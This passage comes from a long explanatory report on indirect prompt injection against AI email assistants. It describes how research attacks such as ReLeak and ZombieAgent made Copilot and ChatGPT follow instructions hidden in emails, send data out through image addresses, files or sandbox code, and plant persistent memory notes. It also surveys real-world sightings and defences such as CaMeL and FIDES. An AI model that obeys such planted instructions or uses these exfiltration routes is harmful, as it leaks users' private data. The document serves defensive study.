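The most important weakness was in the sandbox, not the language model. Lahav told the Tokyo briefing that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as any older means of containment, and that this one failed because it exposed more to attack than it needed to. Other Microsoft cloud products relied on the same faulty component. A model that was better at recognising injections might have stopped this document, but an attacker who found another way to make Copilot run code could still have reached the server.

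### ReLeak

Aim's researchers tested Copilot again after Cato Networks, a network-security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, under the name Cato AI Labs, they published ReLeak, three ways to steal data with a single email. They had used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot, which let them try far more variations than a small team could write by hand.

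All three began when Copilot followed the instructions in the email while handling a normal request. Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop them, as it had with EchoLeak. Copilot then gathered information that the recipient had permission to see, which could include email, documents and financial records. The ways out differed:

- **Image loading.** Copilot put confidential information in an image's address. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the address and so passed the information to the attacker's server.
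- **Background file processing.** Copilot created a file containing an address with the information in it. Microsoft's systems later processed the file and contacted the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- **Code execution.** Copilot ran code in its sandbox, and the code sent the information directly to an outside server.

A leak through the background route is the hardest for a user to trace to its cause. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that the file went to the company's cloud storage and that the data could leave after the conversation had ended. Closing the chat as soon as something looked odd might not have helped Dana. An investigator who checked only her browser's activity during the conversation would have found no sign of the leak.

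The code route worked, although Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Even a careful reader of that documentation, such as Dana's employer, could therefore have applied the trifecta and wrongly concluded that code execution gave data no way out.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that each route worked independently. The routes could also have formed part of a larger attack, but the researchers didn't demonstrate all of them running together. They reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the code route on 17 September, the background route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Cato said it knew of no affected customers, and Punto Informatico also reported no known thefts.

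### Why closing one route left others

An attacker who knew about ReLeak could still have used two of the three routes from 17 September to 11 November, and one from then until 15 November. Any single route was enough to get the data out, so the repairs did not prevent the theft until 15 November.

The same kinds of route also recur in attacks that Microsoft had already fixed:

| Kind of route | What makes the outgoing request | Attacks that used it |
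|---|---|---|
| Image loading | A Microsoft service that fetches the image's address | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak |
| Background file processing | Microsoft's systems, after Copilot has saved a file | ReLeak |
| Code execution | The sandbox, or the server underneath it | ChatMate, ReLeak |

SearchLeak began with a click on a Microsoft link. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that the data left through Bing's image search, on a path similar to ReLeak's. Microsoft had blocked the Teams service that EchoLeak used, but other services could also carry data out. None of these attacks needed a tool for sending email. The outgoing requests came from components built for other purposes, such as displaying a picture or processing a document, which accepted an address even when it contained private data.

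An attacker must get past every defence placed in series, but needs only one open route to send data out. If the routes are independent and route *i* is open with probability *e*ᵢ, the chance that at least one of *m* routes is open is 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₘ).

Suppose Dana's assistant has three possible routes and each has a 20 per cent chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is then 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent in the invented calculation. Closing one route reduces this to 36 per cent, and closing two reduces it to 20 per cent. Adding a feature that creates a fourth such route raises it from 48.8 to 59 per cent. These figures assume that the routes are independent, which is doubtful because one team may have made the same mistake in several features.

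This arithmetic favours a control that covers all outgoing requests over separate repairs to each feature. It also means that every new feature needs to be checked for whether an attacker could misuse it directly, and whether it, or anything that later processes its results, will ever contact an address that the model has written.

### Instructions that stay in memory

An attack normally ends with the conversation, but some assistants keep a memory, a set of notes from past conversations that the product puts into the context of later ones. The notes save Dana from explaining every time that she works in finance and prefers short answers. If a payload can add a note, the attacker's instruction also enters later conversations.

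In January 2026, The Hacker News described ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, as a variant of an earlier attack called ShadowLeak. ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's connections to other companies' apps, such as a mailbox, to bring in the payload without the user clicking anything. It could then send data out through web addresses the attacker had prepared, or put malicious instructions into ChatGPT's memory so that they persisted in later conversations. Shortwave's assistant had a similar weakness in Heinzelmann and Port's tests, as did Microsoft's consumer Copilot in CoSnitch, where the instruction came from a web page.

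With memory, the conditions of the trifecta no longer have to be met in a single conversation. On Monday, Dana's assistant could read the poisoned quotation and save a note without revealing any data. On Thursday, she could ask about salaries in a new conversation that contains no outside document. The assistant would then have the attacker's instruction from the note and private data from her files. A safeguard that blocked outgoing requests only in conversations with outside content would not act on Thursday unless it also tracked where the note came from.

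A saved instruction also gives the attacker more chances without his having to send Dana a second quotation. The chance of getting something valuable out of any one conversation may be low, because most conversations contain nothing he wants and the model often doesn't follow the instruction. If that chance were 5 per cent, and independent each time, the chance of at least one success over 30 conversations would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. In practice, the results would depend on one another, since a model that doesn't follow the instruction in one conversation probably won't follow it in the next.

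According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis warned that an instruction saved through CoSnitch would survive a password change, the end of all open sessions and re-enrolment of the device. The warning is credible, because those measures remove an intruder who has logged in, and this attacker never logged in. The instruction is a note in Dana's own account, and the assistant loads it for her as it is designed to. Varonis also said the instruction would persist "forever", but in any product that lets the user or the company delete notes, it would last only until someone finds and deletes it.

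After this kind of attack, whoever cleans up has to inspect the assistant's memory as well as delete the poisoned email. They can only do that if the product shows what it has saved. It helps a great deal if the product also shows which conversation or document each note came from, because a false instruction can look much like a real preference. For example, Dana might well have asked the assistant to "always include the supplier's account number in summaries".

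### Too little progress?

Cato concluded from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The researchers wrote that Copilot's defences had developed, but so had its abilities, and each new ability gave attackers another way to exploit the old weakness. Cato sells security products and benefits from this kind of alarm, but the claim still deserves an answer because the same researchers attacked the same assistant twice, about 18 months apart, and an email was enough both times.

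The repairs are the main evidence on Microsoft's side. The table shows the time from report to repair. It gives a range where Punto Informatico's dates for ReLeak don't distinguish between the three reports. CVE numbers identify flaws listed in a public catalogue.

| Flaw | Catalogue number | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | After discovery in January 2025 | May 2025 | Up to about 4 months |
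| ChatMate, escape to the server | CVE-2026-32193 | 10 February 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | About 9 weeks |
| ReLeak, code execution | CVE-2026-78501 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak, background files | CVE-2026-124132 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, image loading | CVE-2026-124115 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

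Microsoft made all of these repairs before the researchers published, and customers didn't have to do anything. This is an advantage of a product that runs on its maker's servers, because nobody can forget to install an update. But the table shows little evidence that Microsoft has become faster. Microsoft closed the image route last of the three, at least 87 days after Cato reported it, even though that route should have been the most familiar after EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The image route may have been harder to close without breaking legitimate features, so the delay doesn't prove neglect.

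The number of flaws found isn't a good measure of progress either, because it depends on how hard people look. Cato's AI agents could look harder in 2026 than Aim's researchers could in early 2025. Copilot could have become much more resistant to a typical malicious email while remaining open to the most effective of several thousand. To check this, Cato or Microsoft would need to run the same attacks on the old and new versions, or report what share of the agents' emails failed, which Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't give.

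Cato's criticism is strongest, and seems fair, on the routes by which data can leave. A company can't make its model recognise every malicious email, but it can find out which of its own services will fetch an address on request and decide which of them an assistant's output may reach. EchoLeak identified this kind of problem in 2025, and by the end of 2026 researchers had found another Microsoft service that relayed data in the same way, as well as two other routes. The criticism is little evidence of how well Copilot now resists the injections themselves.

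The lack of known victims is more reassuring for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. Microsoft reported no known victims of EchoLeak, and it runs the servers and could look for traces of the attack, though Ravia doesn't say how Microsoft checked. The report for ReLeak came from Cato, which can't see inside the accounts of Microsoft's customers. Victims would have had little to report, since they didn't need to open the email or approve anything. In the image attacks, the data left through a Microsoft service, so an employer who examined the network traffic might have seen only an employee's computer connecting to Microsoft.

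## What has been seen outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak were all the work of researchers. To judge whether criminals attack people like Dana in the same way, it helps to separate four grades of evidence:

- a demonstration, in which researchers make an attack work on their own accounts or on a test system
- a sighting, in which somebody finds a real attacker's payload in real mail, or on a real web page
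- a success, in which a real recipient's assistant does what the payload asks
- a loss, in which somebody confirms that the recipient or her employer lost money or data as a result

A copy of the email is enough to document an attempted attack. To show that the attack worked, an investigator also needs a record of what the assistant did, and to show that it caused a loss, the investigator has to trace the missing money or data back to the assistant.

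Headlines often blur these grades. ReLeak was a demonstration with no known victims, but TechRadar called it a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test, with no real loss, in which an attacker got from one employee's account to the chief executive's and stole a quarter of a million dollars by wire transfer. The test didn't involve injection, because the attacker already controlled the employee's account and could use the assistant directly.

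### One email for two readers

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing campaign that combined a lure for the recipient with hidden text for their AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and had the same address as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation.

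The email carried a password-protected attachment and included the password. Barracuda says such attachments create a blind spot for traditional email security. Opening this one would lead to stolen login details or malware. The email's hidden text was meant for cases where the recipient overlooked the message. It could make an assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent in an inbox summary, and so persuade the recipient to open it. Like the false price comparison, this payload works without access to private data or a way to send data out.

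The October campaign is a rare observed case of a payload meant for the recipient's own assistant, but Barracuda didn't say how widespread it was. Three months earlier, the company had counted more than a million phishing emails that used a related trick, hidden harmless text that confuses mail filters (Cyber Daily, *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks*, 2026). The October campaign could have been much smaller or just as large.

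There is also no evidence that the hidden text worked. Infosecurity Magazine reports only what it "could" make an assistant do. TecnoAndroid's *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI* dropped this qualification and said that the messages do fool assistants. It is unclear whether the attacker chose the recipients. The matching addresses don't show this, because mass-mailing software can put each recipient's own address in both fields.

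Barracuda gave four other examples, which Infosecurity Magazine calls "real-world":

- an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details
- a CV that told screening software to give the candidate full marks
- a request that pretended to put a customer-service chatbot into maintenance mode, so that it would reveal its configuration
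- web documentation that could make a coding assistant add a line that steals login details

The invoice closely resembles Dana's poisoned quotation. If Barracuda took it from a customer's mail, it is a real case of the kind of attack most relevant to her. But the magazine's account gives no date, number of copies or outcome for any of the four, and the documentation example describes only a possible effect.

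Barracuda has mixed observed attacks with illustrative examples before. In IDM's *Threat Spotlight*, the company said its analysts had "found attacks" with malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails, but its example was a previously reported Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. The invoice is therefore best treated as a possible sighting until Barracuda publishes more about it.

### What companies find when they search

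Microsoft (2026) searched real email for payloads written in invisible characters. At first, its detector kept picking out legitimate messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits were harmless traces left by security and mailbox companies, or messages that researchers were forwarding or testing.

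On 9 February 2026, Microsoft's daily count of emails containing invisible characters jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. On the busiest day, it reached 2.37 million. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI assistant. The emails were ordinary phishing that advertised business loans. The criminals had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise the words, a method made famous by research on prompt injection.

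This is good evidence that one kind of hidden payload was rare in bulk mail. It is much weaker evidence about targeted injection, because Microsoft read only a sample and a single poisoned email would be hard to find among a million loan offers. The detector would also have missed a payload written in visible text in a supplier's terms and conditions.

Other hidden text in real phishing emails has mostly been aimed at security software. Sublime Security, an email-security company, found emails padded with a shoe company's newsletter or an entire romance novel, apparently so that an AI filter would judge them harmless. Luke Wescott, one of its engineers, said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* that he had seen "a few dozen" different cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work". *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol,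 2025) describes an earlier phishing email that may have contained instructions for automated security tools. An attacker who fools a filter is more likely to get the email delivered, but still has to fool the recipient or her assistant.

Sightings on web pages are more common, but none of the pages described here was aimed at a chosen person. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and it also found pranks and harmless notes to AI agents. Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment. Neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported its first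 real-world case of a web page meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

One of these web attacks could easily be mistaken for one that caused a loss. The security company Zscaler found a website offering a fake programming library, with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, and four paid. The attacker's real wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount the website asked for, so there is no evidence that a real agent paid the fee.

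### Companies that asked to be remembered

Ordinary businesses have also tried to influence people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) described this practice in February and called it "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found at least 50 different prompts from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including one that sold security products.

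The prompts were typically in links behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. When a visitor clicked the button, her assistant opened with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved the second instruction as a note, it could favour the company in later answers. Some of the links also arrived by email.

Companies could add such buttons with free software such as CiteMET. According to *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* (de Wet, 2026), CiteMET's maker said the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive. Visitors could read the full request by checking the link before clicking, but someone who clicks a "Summarize" button has no reason to expect it to change her assistant's memory.

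These were commercial attempts to influence anyone who clicked a link, not chosen people, and each link contained the request, as in Reprompt. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

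The finding still matters to Dana because it widens the range of likely attackers. A genuine supplier that tries to plant a recommendation through its website might also put an instruction favouring itself in a quotation, especially if it sees this as marketing.

### Tools for sale

Press reports in the second half of 2026 said that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. One of them, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), traces the claim to research that the email-security company Proofpoint published in July. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate poisoned emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

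Proofpoint obtained examples of what the tools produce. One was an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement containing an instruction to send out every spreadsheet. Proofpoint doubted that an assistant would process the instruction as the criminals intended, because of where they had put it in the file. Another was a calendar invitation that appeared in the recipient's calendar before she accepted it, much like the invitations Nassi and colleagues sent to their own accounts.

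Proofpoint calls these methods "still experimental". The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that any buyer has used the tools successfully. Underhill notes that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using the methods widely.

Criminal interest is growing, however. Bitsight, a security company, studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67 per cent. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the growth was about injection. The most discussed AI subject was still jailbreaking, getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

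### No confirmed targeted case

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a successful targeted injection with a named victim, or of one that investigators have attributed to a known group. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the confirmed victims of all prompt injection, targeted or not, at only a handful.

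The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a known group's malicious script containing text meant to disrupt the AI tools that defenders use to analyse malware. This prompt injection was not meant to steer the recipient's AI assistant.

| Case | What the payload was meant to steer | Did an attacker choose the recipient? | Highest grade established |
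|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak | The recipient's assistant | No real attack | Demonstration |
| Barracuda's October campaign | The recipient's assistant | Not stated | Sighting |
| Barracuda's invoice example | The recipient's assistant | Not stated | Possible sighting |
| AI Recommendation Poisoning | The assistant of anyone who clicked | No | Sighting |
| Fake programming library | Any agent able to pay | No | Sighting |
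| Phishing padded with hidden text | Mail filters | Not stated | Sighting |
| UAC-0099's script | Tools that analyse code | Not stated | Sighting |

### How much the missing reports prove

The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only if successful attacks usually become public. If each success independently has a chance *d* of being noticed, traced to the assistant and published, the chance that none of *N* successes becomes public is (1 − *d*)ᴺ. This falls below 5 per cent after 29 successes if *d* is 10 per cent, but only after 299 if *d* is 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, but there are reasons to think it is low for targeted injection.

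Microsoft was able to find the recommendation prompts because companies had put them in links that appeared repeatedly in email traffic. The quotation sent to Dana may be the only copy, and she may delete it without knowing what it contained.

The assistant's actions can also look normal, because it searches Dana's mail and writes summaries every day with her permission. Gibney, at Forcepoint, tested a deliberately unprotected email summariser and found that hidden text could change its summary without giving the reader any sign of tampering. If Dana paid a false account after reading such a summary, her employer would probably report the loss as invoice fraud, so it would appear in the statistics under that older crime rather than as prompt injection.

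To find the real cause, an investigator would need to know which items were in the assistant's context when it wrote the summary. An employer that kept the email and the payment record, but no list of those items, couldn't tell whether the assistant had misled Dana or she had simply believed a forged quotation. The attacker may also try to remove the evidence. The calendar invitation that Proofpoint examined included an instruction for the assistant to delete the payload after uploading the data.

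But there may be few reports because there are few attacks. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people directly still works so well. This opinion is somewhat more credible because Proofpoint sells email protection and would benefit from making the new threat sound worse. A forged invoice can work whether or not Dana uses an assistant, and the attacker doesn't have to guess which product she has or how its model will respond. The loan advertisers in Microsoft's study similarly used invisible characters to get past filters and relied on the visible text to persuade readers.

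This explanation is probably right for mass mailings up to mid-2026, because several companies were searching for payloads and a large campaign would have given them many copies to find. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about emails sent to one person. The effort an attack takes still matters there, since an attacker who knows enough to forge a supplier's quotation can usually forge its invoice too. He has a better reason to attack the assistant if he wants Dana's documents, because the assistant can search her mailbox, while a forged invoice would only get him money.

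## Protections built into the assistant

The company that makes an assistant can lower most of the factors in the invented calculation by keeping the poisoned quotation out of the context, making the model less likely to follow it, limiting what the assistant can do, and blocking the result. Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model follows the injected instructions. Microsoft prefers guarantees, but says that detecting injections with certainty is an open research problem. Measures that keep the assistant from reading or following an injection are therefore mostly probabilistic, while limits on its actions and outgoing data can be deterministic.

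### Filtering and marking outside text

Removing invisible text when the product converts a file does not stop a payload written in visible text, and Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can contain an injection.

An assistant's maker that also runs the mail system can stop a poisoned email before it reaches the assistant. In July 2026, Microsoft announced that its mail-security product, Defender for Office 365, would quarantine messages it identifies as containing prompt injections. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Defender treats these messages as high-confidence phishing. The protection is on by default, but only for customers with Plan 2 of the product. General release was due in early September. Copilot can also read any shared mailbox its user has access to, so the filter has to cover those mailboxes too.

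If the quotation gets through, the product can mark it as outside text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposed changing such text so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. The method has three forms:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** repeats a special character throughout the text, for example between all the words.
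- **Encoding** converts the text into a standard code that the model can read but that looks nothing like a user's request.

In each form of Spotlighting, the product's own instructions tell the model not to obey any commands in the marked text. Microsoft has since offered it to developers as part of Prompt Shields, its service for detecting injections.

Google's researchers tried a version of this defense on email for Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. They apparently did less to help the model identify who wrote the text, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge a text's source more by how it sounds than by its label. The defense may therefore protect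 Dana less against a payload written as ordinary business prose, which may contain no familiar attack phrases to break up.

### Detecting a payload

Prompt Shields uses a classifier that Microsoft trains on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. When the classifier flags a text, the assistant has to block it or take some other precaution. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past Microsoft's classifiers.

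According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a classifier has to recognise a lie, often without the facts needed to do so. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers tested on ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had authority to process employee records. The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees.

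False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose, for illustration, that Dana's employer receives a million emails, ten of which contain a payload, and a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags one genuine email in a thousand. It will flag nine attacks and about 1,000 genuine emails, so fewer than one flagged email in a hundred is an attack. This problem arises whenever attacks are rare, and targeted attacks are probably very rare. If the maker makes the classifier less sensitive to reduce false alarms, the attacks most likely to get through are those that look most like genuine mail.

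### Passing on only the data the assistant needs

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that a tool usually returns more text than the assistant needs. In their method, a model lists the expected data, with its format and limits, before the assistant opens a file. For Dana's quotation, the list might include a price for each item, as a positive number, and a delivery time in days. Once the file is open, a model extracts those values and passes only them to the assistant. A paragraph telling the assistant to search for salaries is neither a price nor a number of days, so it should not reach the assistant.

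This doesn't work when the assistant needs a long passage, such as to summarise an email. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second check, which gives the passage to a model and detects whether the model tries to use a tool. If it does, the product either rejects the passage or has the model remove the part that caused the attempt.

They tested the method in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces with three open models. The table gives their results for one of these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against the strongest of three ready-made attacks.

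| Protection | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 70.1% | 23.3% |
| Small open-source classifier | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| Tool filter | 65.0% | 5.7% |
| Parsing, then the tool check | 48.5% | 0.5% |

The tool filter has a model choose the necessary tools at the start and switches off the others. It did not reduce the number of tasks completed in these tests, and it would suit Dana's comparison, which needs no tool for sending email. The classifier and the parser stopped more attacks but also blocked a good deal of ordinary work. With Qwen3-32b, parsing and checking reduced the tasks completed from 83.5 to 45.4 per cent, because the model tended to mistake normal data for something dangerous and delete it.

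The model that extracts the data also has to read the payload, so an attacker could write a payload aimed at the extraction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned record could also get through by giving the attacker's address in place of a doctor's. If the user has asked the assistant to pay the doctor, the address has the right format and the payment matches the request. The false account number in Dana's quotation would get through in the same way.

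### Deciding the steps before opening the file

CaMeL takes control of the assistant's actions away from any model that has read outside text. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison, the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but sees only trusted instructions. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL turns this division into a program. For Dana's request, it would work roughly like this:

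1. The privileged model receives Dana's sentence and a description of the available tools, but neither quotation. It writes a short program to find last year's quotation, open the new one, get the prices and terms from each, calculate the differences and show them to Dana.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. Where the program needs something from a PDF, the quarantined model reads the PDF, including any payload, and returns the value.
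3. The software keeps a record of where each value came from. Before every use of a tool, it checks that record against the maker's rules.

The steps are therefore fixed before any model reads the new quotation. The quotation can fill in prices, delivery times and an account number, but it can't add a step. If the payload contains an instruction to find the salary list and email it to the attacker, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it has no tool for either task and the program contains no such step.

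Suppose Dana had also asked the assistant to email the comparison to her manager. The program would then contain a step for sending email, with the manager as the recipient because Dana named him. The quotation could still influence the message, but it couldn't change the address. A rule about private data could also stop the email if it contained something the manager had no right to see.

The quotation can also affect which of the planned steps the software takes. Dana might ask for a letter of complaint if prices have risen by more than 5 per cent, and a letter of acceptance if they haven't. The program will then contain both steps, and a falsely low price in the quotation would make the software write the acceptance. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because Dana had asked for both possibilities.

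CaMeL's protection makes the assistant less useful. The privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. The program also can't adapt to unexpected content. If the new quotation refers to a price list in another attachment, an ordinary assistant would open it, but a CaMeL program without that step would not.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects attack success and task completion in assistants made up of several agents, where one agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to others. They adapted AgentDojo and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent with no protection and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in every agent. The largest drop was for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced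 the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve.

All the remaining successful attacks exploited the same gap. In the researchers' own demonstration, a user asked the assistant to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database of applicants contained a payload. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their programs. But the agent in charge put the summary, including the payload, into its instructions to a third agent, which handled messaging. That agent treated the whole text as its user's request, wrote a program to carry it out, and also emailed the data to an outsider.

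An assistant that reads Dana's mail with one agent and sends messages with another could fail in the same way, even if its maker had protected each agent. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its software blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. With multi-CaMeL, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points.

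### Labels that stay with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft researchers. The model chooses each step as it goes, rather than having to plan everything in advance, while software labels all the data and checks the labels before the assistant acts.

One label records whether the data is trusted. When the assistant combines several pieces of data, the result counts as trusted only if every piece was. The other label records who may read the data. If the readers of two documents are the sets *R*₁ and *R*₂, only people in both sets (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂) may read a text based on both documents. Suppose Dana, her manager and the supplier may read last year's quotation, and Dana and the head of personnel may read the salary list. Then only Dana may read a text based on both.

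FIDES would handle her comparison as follows:

1. Dana's request is trusted, so the model can decide to fetch the two quotations.
2. The new quotation comes from outside and is untrusted. The software stores its contents under a name, such as "quotation 2", and gives the model only the name.
3. The model asks a second, isolated model without tools to compare the stored texts. The software stores the comparison too, and labels it untrusted.
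4. The assistant shows the comparison to Dana.

Dana's request and the maker's rules therefore settle which kinds of action are allowed before the model reads the file. The file can supply the contents of the comparison. The main model can also open and read the stored quotation, but from then on its context is untrusted and the software refuses any consequential action, such as sending an email. If the payload causes the model to try to send last year's prices to the attacker, the attempt breaks two rules, because it comes from an untrusted context and the attacker isn't a permitted reader.

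When the model needs a detail from a file to continue, it can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the quotation includes delivery. A yes or no is too short to contain a payload, so the maker can let the assistant act on the answer, although it may still be false.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one ready-made attack. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary assistant, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. These counts exclude cases that they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, including attacks that altered a text without changing the assistant's actions. Excluding those attacks is reasonable in a test of control over actions, but it means the result doesn't cover an attack that made Dana's assistant misreport the prices.

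The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Simulated setting | Ordinary assistant, no rules | Ordinary assistant, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than an ordinary assistant under the same rules. A maker deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the unprotected product, which completed about 84 per cent of tasks on average, against 50 per cent with FIDES. Part of the drop came from the model's mistakes in handling stored data. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41 to 68 per cent.

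The rest of the loss is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Dana would have the same problem if she asked her assistant to complete a supplier's form and return it as the form directs. No improvement in the model would remove this loss, because FIDES has no means of identifying which of a stranger's instructions Dana would be happy to follow.

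### The Rule of Two

A maker that doesn't want to rebuild its assistant can restrict which abilities it combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the lethal trifecta into a rule for designers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an assistant should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
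- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's rule forbids an assistant with all three properties to act on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the maker must provide another reliable check. The last property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta, which concerned only theft. It includes deleting an appointment as well as sending an email. Saving a note to memory should also count, so the rule would cover an instruction that the assistant saves and follows days later.

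Meta's own example is an assistant that manages an inbox, whose maker can drop any one of the properties. Dana's comparison needs both outside text and private data, so restricting what the assistant can send suits her best. The assistant can read everything and write its comparison freely, but it needs her approval before emailing anyone who isn't a trusted recipient.

The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on how good the model is. But it limits the damage only if the maker correctly identifies every way the product can communicate. A designer who trusted Microsoft's documentation of Copilot's sandbox before ReLeak would have counted one property too few. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't address misinformation in an answer, or a user who approves a warning without reading it.

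### Blocking links and images

EchoLeak and ReLeak sent data out in web addresses, so makers have tried to control which addresses an assistant can load. Microsoft said in 2025 that it blocks known ways of leaking data through images and certain untrusted links, whatever the model writes, and that it looks for variants whenever someone reports a new one. ReLeak sent data out through an image, which shows that Microsoft had not found every variant.

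OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites isn't enough, because a trusted site may forward a request to another site, much as a Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak. OpenAI therefore checks the whole address, not just the site. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations collects public addresses into an index, and ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if it is already in that index. An address with Dana's prices in it would not be there, because nobody had published it before the attack. ChatGPT would then have to find another source or warn her before opening it.

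This test is better than relying on a site's reputation because it targets the private information that makes an address dangerous. However, OpenAI says the test doesn't ensure that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. It also protects only requests that go through the check.

### Asking the user to approve

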